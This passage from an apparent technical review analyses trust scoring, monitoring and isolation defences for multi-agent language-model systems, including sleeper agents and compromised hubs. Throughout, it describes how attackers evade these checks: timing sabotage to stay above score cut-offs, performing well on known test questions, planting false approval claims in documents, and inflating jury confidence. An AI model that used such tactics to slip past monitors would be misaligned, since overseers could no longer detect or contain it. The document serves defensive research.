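The Ericsson design reduced the number of affected services by 61%, from 7.71 to 3.01. Most of the reduction came from each company monitoring its own tools, which alone lowered the number to 3.82. Adding direct warnings between companies, without any penalties for dependent tools, lowered it to 3.24. Monitoring and direct warnings together account for about 95% of the improvement.

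The paper attributes the remaining difference to faster warnings and to the penalties, but a separate test suggests that the penalties contributed almost nothing. When the researchers slowed the Ericsson design's warnings to 0.5 seconds, the mean rose to 3.22, nearly the same as the 3.24 for direct warnings at about that speed. The mean also stayed at 3.03 for every setting of γ tested from 0.1 to 0.9.

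The measure covers only the time before agents learn of the original fault, while penalties for dependent tools are meant to limit harm from those tools after that. The result therefore doesn't show that the penalties are useless. A better test would count the bad actions of dependent tools with the penalties switched on and off.

The researchers assumed the delays rather than measuring them in a real network. The 55 milliseconds reported for the Ericsson design is the sum of three assumed averages: 12.5 to update the score, 29 to deliver the warning and 13.5 to process it. For the 12.5, they also assumed that the owner's system recognises the fault almost at once. When each company monitored only its own tools, they typically allowed several seconds for that step. A compromised agent that hid its behaviour could go unnoticed for much longer, and quick delivery of the warning would not help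 until someone detected it.

The paper also doesn't make clear what the simulation counted as an affected service. It describes the count as the delay multiplied by the rate at which agents call the tool. At two calls a minute, a three-hour delay would give 360 calls rather than 7.71, and a 55-millisecond delay would give almost none rather than 3.01. The numbers may still rank the arrangements correctly, but they are a poor basis for estimating the damage in a real network.

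### How many tools lose trust wrongly

In 200 further runs with a γ of 0.5, Sharma and colleagues checked whether the penalties led to restrictions on the right tools. Of the tools restricted after such penalties, 68.3% were faulty (the precision) and the other 31.7% had been wrongly penalised. Of the faulty tools, 91.7% were restricted (the recall).

These results are probably too favourable. To add faults, the researchers gave each tool that the penalties had affected a 30% chance of a fault of its own. They also counted a tool as faulty if bad input had lowered the quality of its output by at least 15%. Placing faults in tools the penalties had already affected makes the penalties look more accurate and leaves few faults elsewhere for them to miss. A fairer test would place the faults independently of the penalties.

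Raising γ lowered the share of demotions that were wrong, which seems surprising because it makes the penalties larger. Multiplying this share by the number of demotions helps to explain the result:

| γ | Demotions per 100 events | Share that were wrong | Wrong demotions per 100 events | Correct demotions per 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 36.9% | 7 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 37.1% | 11 | 18 |
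| 0.5 | 42 | 31.7% | 13 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 25.2% | 14 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 19.5% | 12 | 52 |

Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 nearly doubled the number of wrong demotions but increased correct ones almost fivefold, so the share of demotions that were wrong fell. Part of the increase in correct demotions may come from how the researchers planted faults, since larger penalties affect more tools. The table also leaves out sound tools that lost points without changing state, although their lower scores bring them closer to demotion.

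The paper's advice on γ is inconsistent. One passage suggests a low γ for safety-critical services, to avoid missing faulty tools, but a later table recommends 0.7 to 0.9 for them. The later advice fits the simulation better, because larger penalties led to more correct demotions. However, the paper reports recall only for a γ of 0.5, so it doesn't show how many faulty tools the other settings missed.

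Penalizing a tool only once for the same cause also reduced wrong demotions. A single bad update can make a tool's recommendations drift and worsen the network's performance, and each effect lowers the tool's score. If both occur within 60 seconds and come from the same action, the design applies only the larger penalty. Without this rule, the share of wrong demotions rose from 31.7% to 38.9%.

The hop limit had less effect in the simulation. No penalty went further than three hops, even when the researchers raised the limit to ten. They attribute this to damping, but the procedure has no rule that stops a penalty once it becomes small. The dependency graph was probably too shallow for longer paths, so the test doesn't show how the design would behave in a deeper network.

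### Matching the penalty to real influence

A default γ of 0.5 assumes that half of the reason for suspicion survives each hop. Available measurements from language-model agents suggest that influence can fade faster. *Contagion Networks* measured how agents pass on preferences. Multiplying the influence at each link along a chain gave 0.0126, whereas a γ of 0.5 gives 0.25 after two hops and 0.125 after three. When all three agents evaluated one another, their preferences reinforced each other instead of fading. These results suggest that one γ won't suit every network. They don't provide a better default, because they concern preferences rather than harmful instructions, which may copy themselves without weakening.

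The number of sources also matters. In the same paper, three evaluators instead of one reduced the influence on an agent by about 69%. But in the Ericsson design, an agent that gets all its data from a faulty source loses as many points as one that gets a tenth of its data there. An operator could multiply the penalty by the share of an agent's input that came from the faulty source. If C got a quarter of its input from H, it would lose 5 points instead of 20 and still have 80. The smaller penalty would be too lenient if a single false message from H could mislead C, so the operator would also have to check C's recent work, starting with its riskiest actions.

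### False reports and missing links

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of trust scores. Companies may exaggerate faults in competitors' tools and play down faults in their own. The paper relies on performance data and records of past actions to expose false reports afterwards, but by then the penalties have spread. In the seven-agent example, a false report against H with a P₀ of 40 would lower the scores of five other agents and put three of them under closer monitoring. The simulation included accidental faults but no attackers, so its error rates don't apply to deliberate false reports.

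The proofs also assume that warnings arrive reliably and in order. If a connection fails, the company at the other end doesn't learn of the fault until service suffers. The system can't change the scores of tools whose owners haven't adopted the design, so a tool that depends on a faulty one may keep full trust.

Larger simulations, with up to 1,000 tools, needed only 12.4 milliseconds to calculate the penalties, but they kept the average degree at 2.3. The researchers leave denser networks to future work. A single report, true or false, could lower the most scores in those networks.

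## Lowering and restoring trust over time

Damping and hop limits control how far a penalty spreads from one agent to others. An operator also has to decide how fast an agent's own score should fall when its behavior changes, and how the agent can earn trust back. Lowering the score quickly limits the harm from a compromised hub but punishes honest agents for ordinary mistakes. Letting it recover quickly helps honest agents, but it also helps attackers.

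### Forgetting old evidence

ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the plain beta score assumes an agent's chance of doing good work never changes. A takeover breaks this assumption. If an agent has 200 good outcomes and then 5 bad ones, its score is still 201/207, or 0.971.

One remedy, called forgetting, goes back to Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). Each time the system records an outcome, it first shrinks the totals of good and bad outcomes, r and s:

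new r = λr + x, new s = λs + (1 − x)

Here x is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and λ is the forgetting factor, between 0 and 1. The latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) notes that the system forgets nothing when λ is 1.

With a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of good outcomes raises r to only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which gives a score of 11/12, or 0.917. Five bad outcomes then reduce r to 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 and raise s to 4.10, so the score falls to 6.90/12, or 0.575.

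| Forgetting factor | Score after 200 good outcomes | After 5 more, all bad | Bad outcomes needed to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.995 | 0.971 | 201 |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.934 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.749 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.575 | 7 |

The lower factors reveal a takeover sooner, but they also make honest agents' scores less reliable. With a factor of 0.9, an honest agent that does 90% of its jobs well has an average score of 0.833, and two mistakes in a row lower that to 0.691. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends storing the uncertainty, 2/(r + s + 2), alongside the score. Without forgetting, the uncertainty is 1% after 205 outcomes. With a factor of 0.9, it never falls below 17%, because the stored evidence never exceeds the equivalent of ten outcomes.

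### Agents that nobody uses

Some systems forget by the clock instead of by the job. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service on which AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. A rating loses half its weight every three days. Cairn then mixes the beta score, μ, with a neutral 0.5:

score = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3)

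n is the total weight of the remaining ratings, and c is the confidence they justify. Suppose two agents have 20 fresh ratings each, all good for one and all bad for the other, and nobody uses either of them again:

| Days without use | Agent with good ratings | Agent with bad ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

After twelve days the two are hard to tell apart. This is a problem for an agent that does rare but important work, such as restoring a system after a failure. Data from human communities suggest that slower forgetting has the same effect over a longer time. *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities* (2022) multiplies the reputations of people who answer questions online by 0.96 each day. At that rate, a reputation of 100 falls to the threshold of 1 after about 113 days of inactivity, and a reputation of 10 does so after about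 56 days.

An agent with bad ratings benefits when others avoid it, because those ratings fade over time. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that worked correctly at first and then always failed. The system detected 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. Other agents then mostly avoided them until the bad ratings faded. Each time that happened, another agent tried them again, the job failed, and the system flagged them again.

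Avoiding suspect agents entirely made persistent liars harder to identify. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified the liars with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.00. When they chose partners in proportion to trust, F1 was 0.94. When they used only partners above a fixed score and confidence, it fell to 0.07, because too few agents dealt with the liars to produce the ratings that would expose them. A system that forgets therefore needs a way to keep testing agents it no longer uses.

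Saved scores can also mislead agents. Cairn calculates the fading whenever an agent looks up a score, but a stored copy stays the same until the next rating arrives, when all the accumulated fading appears as one drop. If agents react to the speed of a fall, as in da Gama Batista and colleagues' panic term, they could mistake a month without new ratings for a sudden crisis.

### Alternating good and bad conduct

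An attacker who understands the scoring can stay just above the cut-off. Suppose the forgetting factor is 0.9 and agents stop using a partner whose score is below 0.7. A compromised agent that sabotages every fifth job never falls below 0.71, so the others never stop using it. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) explains that such attacks exploit a tolerance that honest participants need, since a bad connection can damage a file nobody tampered with.

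Forgetting old outcomes helps an attacker who works in bursts. After the five bad outcomes in the earlier example, 11 good ones bring the score back above 0.8. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) tested two kinds of average on a network of devices under an attack that switched on and off. An average over the whole history reacted too late, and one that favoured recent data rose again too quickly. At several points during the attack, both averages were high enough for the data to count as usable.

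Both papers recommend that trust fall faster than it rises. In the streaming paper, a given number of bad deliveries must lower trust by more than the same number of good deliveries would raise it. The more recent design in *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) raises trust slowly, so that a few good services cannot restore it to a high level.

A simple version moves the score a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after a good outcome and towards 0 after a bad one. The table compares a rule that uses a fraction of 0.1 for both gains and losses with one that uses 0.02 for gains and 0.2 for losses. For each rule, it shows the range the score settles into when bad outcomes come at regular intervals.

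| Bad outcomes | Equal gains and losses | Slow gains, fast losses |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5th | 0.76–0.84 | 0.24–0.30 |
| Every 10th | 0.85–0.94 | 0.40–0.50 |
| Every 100th | 0.90–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 |

The second rule clearly exposes the agent that sabotages every fifth job, but it also destroys trust in an honest agent that makes a mistake in every tenth. Unequal rates therefore suit work in which honest agents rarely fail, such as delivering an intact file. They are riskier for language-model agents, which often make mistakes on hard tasks, unless the operator bases the rates on how often honest agents fail at the same kind of task.

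*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* also recommends comparing short-term and long-term conduct, which may separate sabotage from honest mistakes more fairly. Suppose two agents each fail at one job in ten, but one spreads its failures evenly and the other does 45 good jobs and then 5 bad ones. With a factor of 0.99, both scores stay around 0.9. With a factor of 0.9, the first agent's score never drops below 0.79, but the second's falls to 0.57 in every cycle. The operator has to keep past scores to see these drops, since the current score alone may look fine. A patient attacker could still spread its sabotage as evenly as honest mistakes.

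### Trust in fixed steps

In the Ericsson design, Sharma and colleagues combine the trust score with fixed states and waiting periods. These are the rules for each state, with the default numbers:

| State | What the tool may do | Moves down | Moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Work under closer observation | To Monitored after more than 5 anomalies; to Revoked at once after a critical violation | To Trusted after 7 days with fewer than 2 anomalies |
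| Trusted | Everything in its remit | To Monitored as soon as its score is below 70 | – |
| Monitored | The same, under closer observation | To Restricted if its score is below 50 after at least 24 hours | To Trusted with a score of 80 and 14 days without anomalies |
| Restricted | Read data but change nothing | To Revoked if its score is below 20 after at least 4 hours | To Monitored with a score of 70 and an operator's approval |
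| Revoked | Nothing | Permanent removal, if an operator confirms | To Restricted with an operator's approval, once someone has fixed the cause |

This is another way to make trust easier to lose than to regain. A tool can leave the Trusted state immediately but needs at least 14 days to return. Each further revocation also doubles the observation period for readmission, from 7 days to 14, 28 and at most 56. The paper doesn't explain how this period fits its other rules, which return a revoked tool to Restricted rather than Learning. The paper also leaves unclear whether a monitored tool needs an operator's approval to become Trusted again. Its list of transitions doesn't require approval, but the diagram's caption requires it for every recovery.

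The slow return hinders an attacker less than it seems to, because a monitored tool keeps all its powers. If its score recovers during the 24 hours, the system cancels the pending restriction. A compromised tool could therefore do harm, behave well until its score rises back above 50, and start again. It would never regain the Trusted state, but it might not need that state to keep doing harm.

Monitoring, the first step down, can also start late. It begins only when a tool's score falls below 70. Under the default weights, a single fault lowers the score by at most 30 points, so a tool with a perfect score would still have at least 70 after one fault.

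### Who benefits from the 28 hours

With the default waiting periods, revoking a trusted tool takes at least 28 hours. Suppose false evidence against H, the hub that the other agents in the seven-agent example all depend on, lowers its score from 85 to 45. If an investigator refutes the evidence within a day, H's score recovers and H never stops working.

If the evidence is true, the attacker keeps H's full powers for the first 24 hours. By Sharma and colleagues' linear estimate of damage, a tool that agents call ten times an hour would multiply the number of affected network elements by 241 in that time. After that, H could still read data but could no longer change anything. The system would never revoke H at a score of 45, because revocation requires a score below 20.

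A new tool that commits a critical violation loses all access at once, while a trusted tool that does the same does not lose all access until 28 hours later. An operator can override the wait by changing the tool's policy, but someone has to be available and confident enough to do it, and the system is meant to run without constant human attention.

The agents that use a tool don't have to wait either. In the paper's example, the other company's agent receives a warning when the tool enters the Monitored state and immediately stops using the tool's recommendations. This removes much of the danger from a compromised tool, but also much of the protection that the waiting periods give a wrongly accused one. Such a tool keeps its permissions but loses the users that don't wait.

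The simulation provides little evidence about whether the steps are worth having. Sharma and colleagues report no unnecessary revocations, but they count a revocation as unnecessary only if the tool's score was above the restriction threshold, and their rules make such revocations impossible. In a separate test, 1.8% of tools were revoked without a severe fault of their own. The researchers also argue that wrongful restrictions correct themselves at the next clean evaluation, although their rules require an operator's approval. They have not yet compared the design with one that has fewer states.

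### Testing agents with known answers

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tests trust scores as a defence for language-model agents. The system's owner measures how often each agent is right and writes the resulting score next to every message the agent sends. The receiving agents have instructions to rank their peers by score and follow the most trusted ones, even against the majority. Only an agent's first answer to a question counts towards its score, so an honest agent loses no trust if others mislead it during the discussion.

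The researchers compared three ways to set the weights:

- **Warm-up:** The agents first answer ten questions with known answers. Each agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The weights then stay fixed.
- **Sparse updates:** All weights start at 0.5, and the owner adjusts them after a random 20% of the real questions.
- **Both:** The warm-up sets the first weights, and sparse updates change them later.

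An update works as follows:

error = result − weight

smoothed error = 0.8 × previous smoothed error + 0.2 × error

new weight = weight + 0.4 × smoothed error

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight stays between 0 and 1. The smoothing keeps one mistake from changing the weight much. For an agent that starts at 0.5 and is always wrong, the weight falls to 0.46, 0.39 and 0.30 after the first three updates and reaches zero at the seventh. If one question in five is scored, reaching zero takes about 35 questions.

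The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the three positions in the network and both sets of questions. In the last two columns, the attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up and answers them correctly.

| Language model | No defence | Warm-up | Sparse updates | Warm-up, attacker prepared | Both, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 35% | 78% | 36% |
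| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well for every model against an attacker that is always wrong. Sparse updates helped four of the five models but made MiniMax-M2.5 easier to mislead, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

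The paper doesn't report the defence's results separately for an attacker at the hub, but the averages allow an estimate. Without a defence, an attacker at the hub misled GPT-5 mini agents 39% of the time under the same instructions. With the warm-up, the average over all three positions was 2%. If each position counted equally, the rate at the hub can't have been much above 7%, even if the attack never worked at the other two. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula predicts no benefit at the hub, but the label shows the leaves that the hub is unreliable, which probably makes them keep their own answers.

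### When the attacker prepares for the test

When an attacker behaved well during the warm-up, the fixed weights were worse than no defence. With GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 95%. The honest agents were instructed to follow the most trusted agent, and the attacker had just received a perfect score in the test, so the defence in effect led them to follow the attacker.

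Adding sparse updates repaired much of the damage. Under the update rule, the weight of an attacker that starts at 1 and is always wrong falls below 0.5 after four scored questions, or about 20 questions in all. Until then the attacker has an undeserved advantage, which helps to explain why three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. The combined method kept the attack success rate below the no-defence level for the other two, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B.

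These updates raise trust almost as fast as they lower it. An attacker whose weight has dropped to zero needs only five correct scored answers to get back above 0.5. The random choice of questions makes it harder for an attacker to time its good behaviour, but the paper doesn't test one that alternates between good and bad behaviour.

An attacker might defeat the defence altogether with a simpler trick, giving the right answer first and then arguing for a wrong one during the discussion. Because only first answers count, the attacker's weight would stay high. Scoring final answers as well would catch this but also penalise honest agents that the attacker had persuaded. An owner could instead check which agents were first to argue for the wrong answer.

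The warm-up doesn't cover an attacker that wants to influence only certain decisions, a problem that the paper's discussion raises. An agent could answer every general question correctly and lie only about one supplier. To catch this, test questions would have to resemble the decisions that matter most, and the agents would have to be unable to tell the questions from real work.

For many real decisions, nobody knows the right answer at the time. Scoring an agent by its agreement with other agents is dangerous, because a hub influences what the others agree on. Scoring it when the result becomes known is safer, even if that takes weeks. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recommends timing rewards by the slowest relevant signal. For agents, this would mean that quick successes raise trust only provisionally, while clear evidence of harm lowers it at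 once. New agents would have to wait longer for important work.

### What the defence costs honest agents

According to its ICML summary, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reduces the attacker's influence "without sacrificing cooperative performance", but the results it gives for its defence are all attack success rates. Supporting the claim about performance would require measuring how often teams reach the right answer with the defence on and no attacker present.

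Some loss can be expected, partly because ten questions are a small sample. An agent that is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would give it a weight of 0.36 or less instead of 0.64. The instruction to follow the most trusted agents also makes the group less likely to use a good argument from a less trusted one. In a team of specialists, the agent with the lowest overall accuracy may be the only one that knows the answer to a particular question.

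The owner also needs a supply of questions with known answers and the authority to score every agent. This is realistic inside one company. In an open network, where agents belong to different owners, the scorer would be a hub that an attacker could take over.

### When to lower trust gradually

Let p be the chance that a suspect agent is really compromised. C is the cost of stopping it during an investigation if it is sound, and D is the damage it would do in that time if it is compromised. Stopping it at once is the better choice if

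p > C / (C + D)

If stopping a sound agent would do as much harm as leaving a compromised one running, the operator should stop the agent only when it is more likely than not to be compromised. If leaving a compromised agent running would do 20 times as much harm, a 5% chance of compromise is enough. Both harms are usually greater for a hub, because many agents depend on its work and many believe its claims, so its importance alone doesn't settle whether to stop it. Whether others can undo what it does often matters more.

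Lowering trust gradually is best when the evidence is weak or noisy and the agent's actions are easy to reverse. Such evidence includes a few poor answers, a slow drift in recommendations or an endorsement of an agent that later went bad. More outcomes will soon show whether the agent has changed, and an agent that is still sound can keep working in the meantime. Cutting trust immediately is better when a single piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, such as proof that someone has stolen the agent's credentials, or when the agent's next action could cause irreparable harm.

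An operator can also adjust an agent's powers separately from its trust score. After a serious but uncertain warning, the operator could immediately stop the agent from making payments or changing live systems, but lower its score only as evidence arrives. The operator could also give the agent supervised test jobs, which would supply the evidence that Cairn's strict filter cut off and let a wrongly accused agent clear its record.

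## Isolating a compromised agent

Lowering a compromised agent's trust score stops it only if other agents act on the score. To be sure of stopping the agent, an operator has to block its messages, cut its links to other agents or remove its power to act. Researchers have tested all three with language-model agents. A narrower restriction disrupts less if the agent turns out not to be compromised, but it leaves an attacker more ways to use the agent if it is.

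### Blocking messages

The narrowest form of isolation blocks harmful messages but leaves the sender in the network. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, a filter that checks each message for six faults before delivery: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear expression and poor writing.

The filter doesn't ask a language model for its opinion of the message. Instead, it runs the message through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and records the model's attention weights. These internal numbers determine how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) influences what the model produces next. The parts of the model that assign the weights are its attention heads. For a message of n tokens with weights w₁ to wₙ, a head's score is

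(w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging each head's scores over the model's 32 layers leaves 32 numbers per message. Six simple statistical models, one for each fault, turn these numbers into probabilities. The filter blocks the message if any probability is above its cut-off.

In tests with several kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77–90% of harmful messages. When there was no attack, it flagged 7–10% of the messages on questions the agents answered correctly. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the messages, caught 50–68% and took almost 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for A-Trust.

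The filter is less useful when harmful messages are rare, because a larger share of the messages it blocks are sound. Suppose it blocks 85% of harmful messages and 8% of sound ones. If a quarter of all messages are harmful, 78% of the blocked messages will be harmful. If only one message in 100 is harmful, only 10% of the blocked messages will be. The researchers chose cut-offs that give equal weight to missing harmful messages and blocking sound ones. An operator of a large network where attacks are rare would probably want higher cut-offs.

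He and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker controls most of the group. The table covers four agents that could all message one another while answering physics questions. One attack rewrote messages to make the group refuse the task, and another inserted errors into the messages.

| Compromised agents | Harmful messages caught | Refusals, without and with A-Trust | Wrong answers after inserted errors, without and with A-Trust |
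|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 81–88% | 94.6%, 23.5% | 74.5%, 49.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 78–86% | 96.3%, 26.1% | 76.3%, 50.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 76–84% | 97.2%, 28.4% | 77.4%, 54.2% |

The agents got 39.6% of the questions wrong even without an attack, so A-Trust removed most of the errors the attack added. It worked almost as well against three compromised agents as against one, although the paper's text puts refusals in the three-agent case below 25%, which contradicts its table. The task partly explains the similar results, because one uncompromised agent can answer a physics question alone and loses little if the filter blocks everything the other three send.

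Even when nobody attacks, the filter raised the error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the task and network, although the paper describes the loss as under 2%. The filter is weakest on facts. With a single cut-off, it caught 91% of factual errors but flagged 33% of messages that had none. In uncertain cases, the system therefore uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the claim with a web search. A search can't verify a claim about a private system, such as whether a supplier's latest update is safe.

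The same system can remove an agent if the filter has flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions. This rule removed every attacker and no sound agents, and it cut the refusal attack's success rate to 2.5% or less. But an agent that sent harmful messages only half the time would have about 47% of its messages flagged, so the rule would probably never remove it. He and colleagues argue that their records would expose an agent that behaves well before it attacks, but they did not test this.

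### Cutting links

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the outgoing links of suspect agents. After each round of discussion, it maps all the messages between agents. A graph neural network, a program that learns patterns in such maps, then uses each agent's messages and those of its neighbours to estimate the chance that the agent is under attack. In the next round, a flagged agent can still receive messages but can't send any.

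These are the attack success rates for agents in a chain that answered CommonsenseQA questions while some of them spread misinformation:

| Language model | Before discussion | After three rounds | After three rounds, with links cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 50.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4% | 52.2% | 35.3% |

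For three of the four models, cutting links brought the rate back to about where it began. This is roughly the most the method can do, because it stops harmful content from spreading but doesn't repair an agent that already has it. The limit is clearer in an attack through the agents' tools. With Llama 3.1 70B, this attack succeeded 50% of the time before any discussion, 70% after three rounds and still 61% with links cut.

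The method also worked in larger networks without retraining, where it lowered the success rate of misinformation attacks by 19.5 to 39.2 percentage points. But the program has to learn from labelled examples of attacks, so it may miss unfamiliar ones. A flagged agent also keeps its incoming links, so an attacker could still use it to collect private information.

### Replacing the agent

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cuts a suspect agent's links in both directions and replaces the agent with a clean copy. It is designed for sleeper agents, which work normally until a particular request triggers harmful behaviour.

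A small language model first screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. If the instruction looks harmful or ambiguous, a jury of other agents votes on it. The system picks jurors with relevant expertise and sufficient trust, and calculates

risk = sum of (vote × trust × confidence) / sum of (trust × confidence)

A vote is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The result then changes the sender's trust score, which is

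trust = g / (g + b)

Each safe instruction adds a weight c to a running total g, and each unsafe one adds c × Ψ to a separate total b. The weight c is higher for more important tasks, and Ψ is a penalty factor well above 1. The system isolates an agent whose trust falls below 0.3.

This is a beta score with heavier penalties but no forgetting, so a hub with a long record would still be slow to lose its links. Suppose c is 1 and Ψ is 5. An agent with 10 safe instructions falls below 0.3 after 5 unsafe ones, but an agent with 100 safe instructions needs 47. In the paper's example, a sleeper agent mixed attacks with normal work, and the system did not isolate it until turn 69. The jury can block individual instructions in the meantime.

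A compromised hub could also serve on the jury. Suppose H has a trust score of 0.95 and votes "safe" with full confidence, while A and B each have a trust score of 0.8 and vote "harmful" with a confidence of 0.5. The risk comes to 0.8/1.75 = 0.46, so H outweighs A and B combined. Jurors report their own confidence, so an attacker can always claim full confidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes most jurors are honest.

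They tested it on programming tasks, with five ordinary tasks for every attack, using four agent frameworks and five language models:

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after any failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The first row excludes attacks that the language models refused without help, about 7% of the total. AgentShield, an earlier defence, stopped 48.7%.

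For every 100 attacks and 500 ordinary tasks, immediate isolation would stop about 2.4 more attacks than DynaTrust but complete 92 fewer tasks. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than about 38 times as much harm as a failed task. That could be true of an agent that controls payments or a power supply, but probably not of one that drafts code for later review.

DynaTrust's advantage comes partly from keeping a trust history. Without that history, the system stopped about 80% of attacks on average and had a false alarm rate of 6.6%.

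The replacement inherits the old agent's role and links but not its memory. In the example, its trust reached about 0.95 almost at once. This keeps the work going, but it is dangerous if the attacker can still get in, for example with a stolen password or through instructions planted in a document that the role requires the agent to read. The replacement can then be compromised in the same way, with its trust restored. *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, an August 2026 preprint by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, found that self-copying instructions can spread through the ordinary files that agents use as memory. An operator therefore has to check those files before giving them to the replacement.

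### Limiting what the agent can do

The most direct protection against harmful actions doesn't require anyone to notice that an agent is compromised. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a system with four roles. A supervisor assigns a task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on an email database. Of the 60 test tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were unsafe.

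In the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe action. They then made the executor check for a digitally signed approval for that particular task and consult a separate list of permitted actions before acting. The validator was still compromised in every trial, but the executor carried out no unsafe actions.

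When the attacker had the signing key, the list alone blocked every unsafe action, while the signed approval alone gave no protection. A signature shows only where an approval came from, not whether the action is allowed. Signatures can still stop attackers who lack the key, but this test didn't measure that.

The perfect result depends on a complete and accurate list. The first version used the labels the researchers used to grade the trials. They then wrote a second version without using the labels. It also blocked everything, but it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. Real lists have gaps, and many harmful actions are within an agent's normal permissions. For example, a compromised hub that is allowed to change antenna settings could choose bad ones. The list would need to limit the settings themselves, and it still wouldn't stop the hub from giving other agents false information.

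The second attack planted a false claim of prior approval in a document that the researcher agent read. The validator approved no unsafe tasks as a result, but it rejected 49.1% of the safe ones. When an observer, another call to the same language model, removed claims of prior approval before the text reached the validator, the validator rejected only 7.4% of safe tasks. It then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks blocked them all.

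The false approvals were easy to spot, and the observer removed them in 97.2% of cases. A subtler attack would probably get past it more often. The 49.1% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 70%. The attack illustrates how an attacker can disrupt a system by making its guards reject legitimate work, even if they approve no harmful actions.

### Making the other agents warier

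An operator can also prepare the other agents instead of isolating the compromised one. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated agents working towards a shared goal. An attacker compromised one agent and used it to corrupt the rest with malicious instructions, which agents passed on over several hops.

The researchers tried two "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of having received a malicious instruction and handled it safely. They also tried two versions of a general safety instruction. These defences reduced both the spread of malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out, but they tended to make agents less cooperative, as measured by how often agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions. A vaccinated agent can mistake such an instruction for an attack, because both differ from its normal work.

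This drawback, the "security tax" of the paper's title, affects every agent all the time, even if no attack comes. Isolation causes little disruption until an alarm is raised, but it needs someone or something to identify the compromised agent. Vaccination doesn't require this, so it can help against a compromise that nobody has noticed. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists secure coordination at scale without a loss of efficiency as an open problem.

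*Cowpox*, a defence for agents that process both images and text, helps infected agents recover. In the epidemic model, this raises the clearing rate, while cutting links raises the threshold the spread must exceed, so the two could work together. Microsoft Research also saw early signs that some networks become more resistant without a planned defence.

### When the compromised agent is a hub

A hub is hard to isolate because other agents need its work and often reach one another only through it. In the tests of message filters and link cutting, every agent could try to answer the question alone, so silencing one did little harm. In a real network, agents may have to stop work when a hub stops supplying data or assigning tasks.

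Removing H from the seven-agent example leaves four parts: A with D, B with E, C alone and F alone. The operator needs at least three new links to reconnect them. Linking A to B, C and F keeps all agents within three hops of each other, but it gives A four contacts and makes it the new hub. Linking D to B, E to C and C to F gives no agent more than two contacts, but a message from A to F then takes five hops, and any failure along the way stops it.

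A substitute that is ready before the attack avoids this rebuilding. The simplest is a fixed fallback. In the Ericsson example of Sharma and colleagues, the agent that relied on the faulty tool goes back to its own baseline settings for the mobile network. Those settings may perform worse than good recommendations, but they don't depend on another agent. A fixed fallback works for a hub that gives advice, but a hub that coordinates changing tasks needs a replacement agent.

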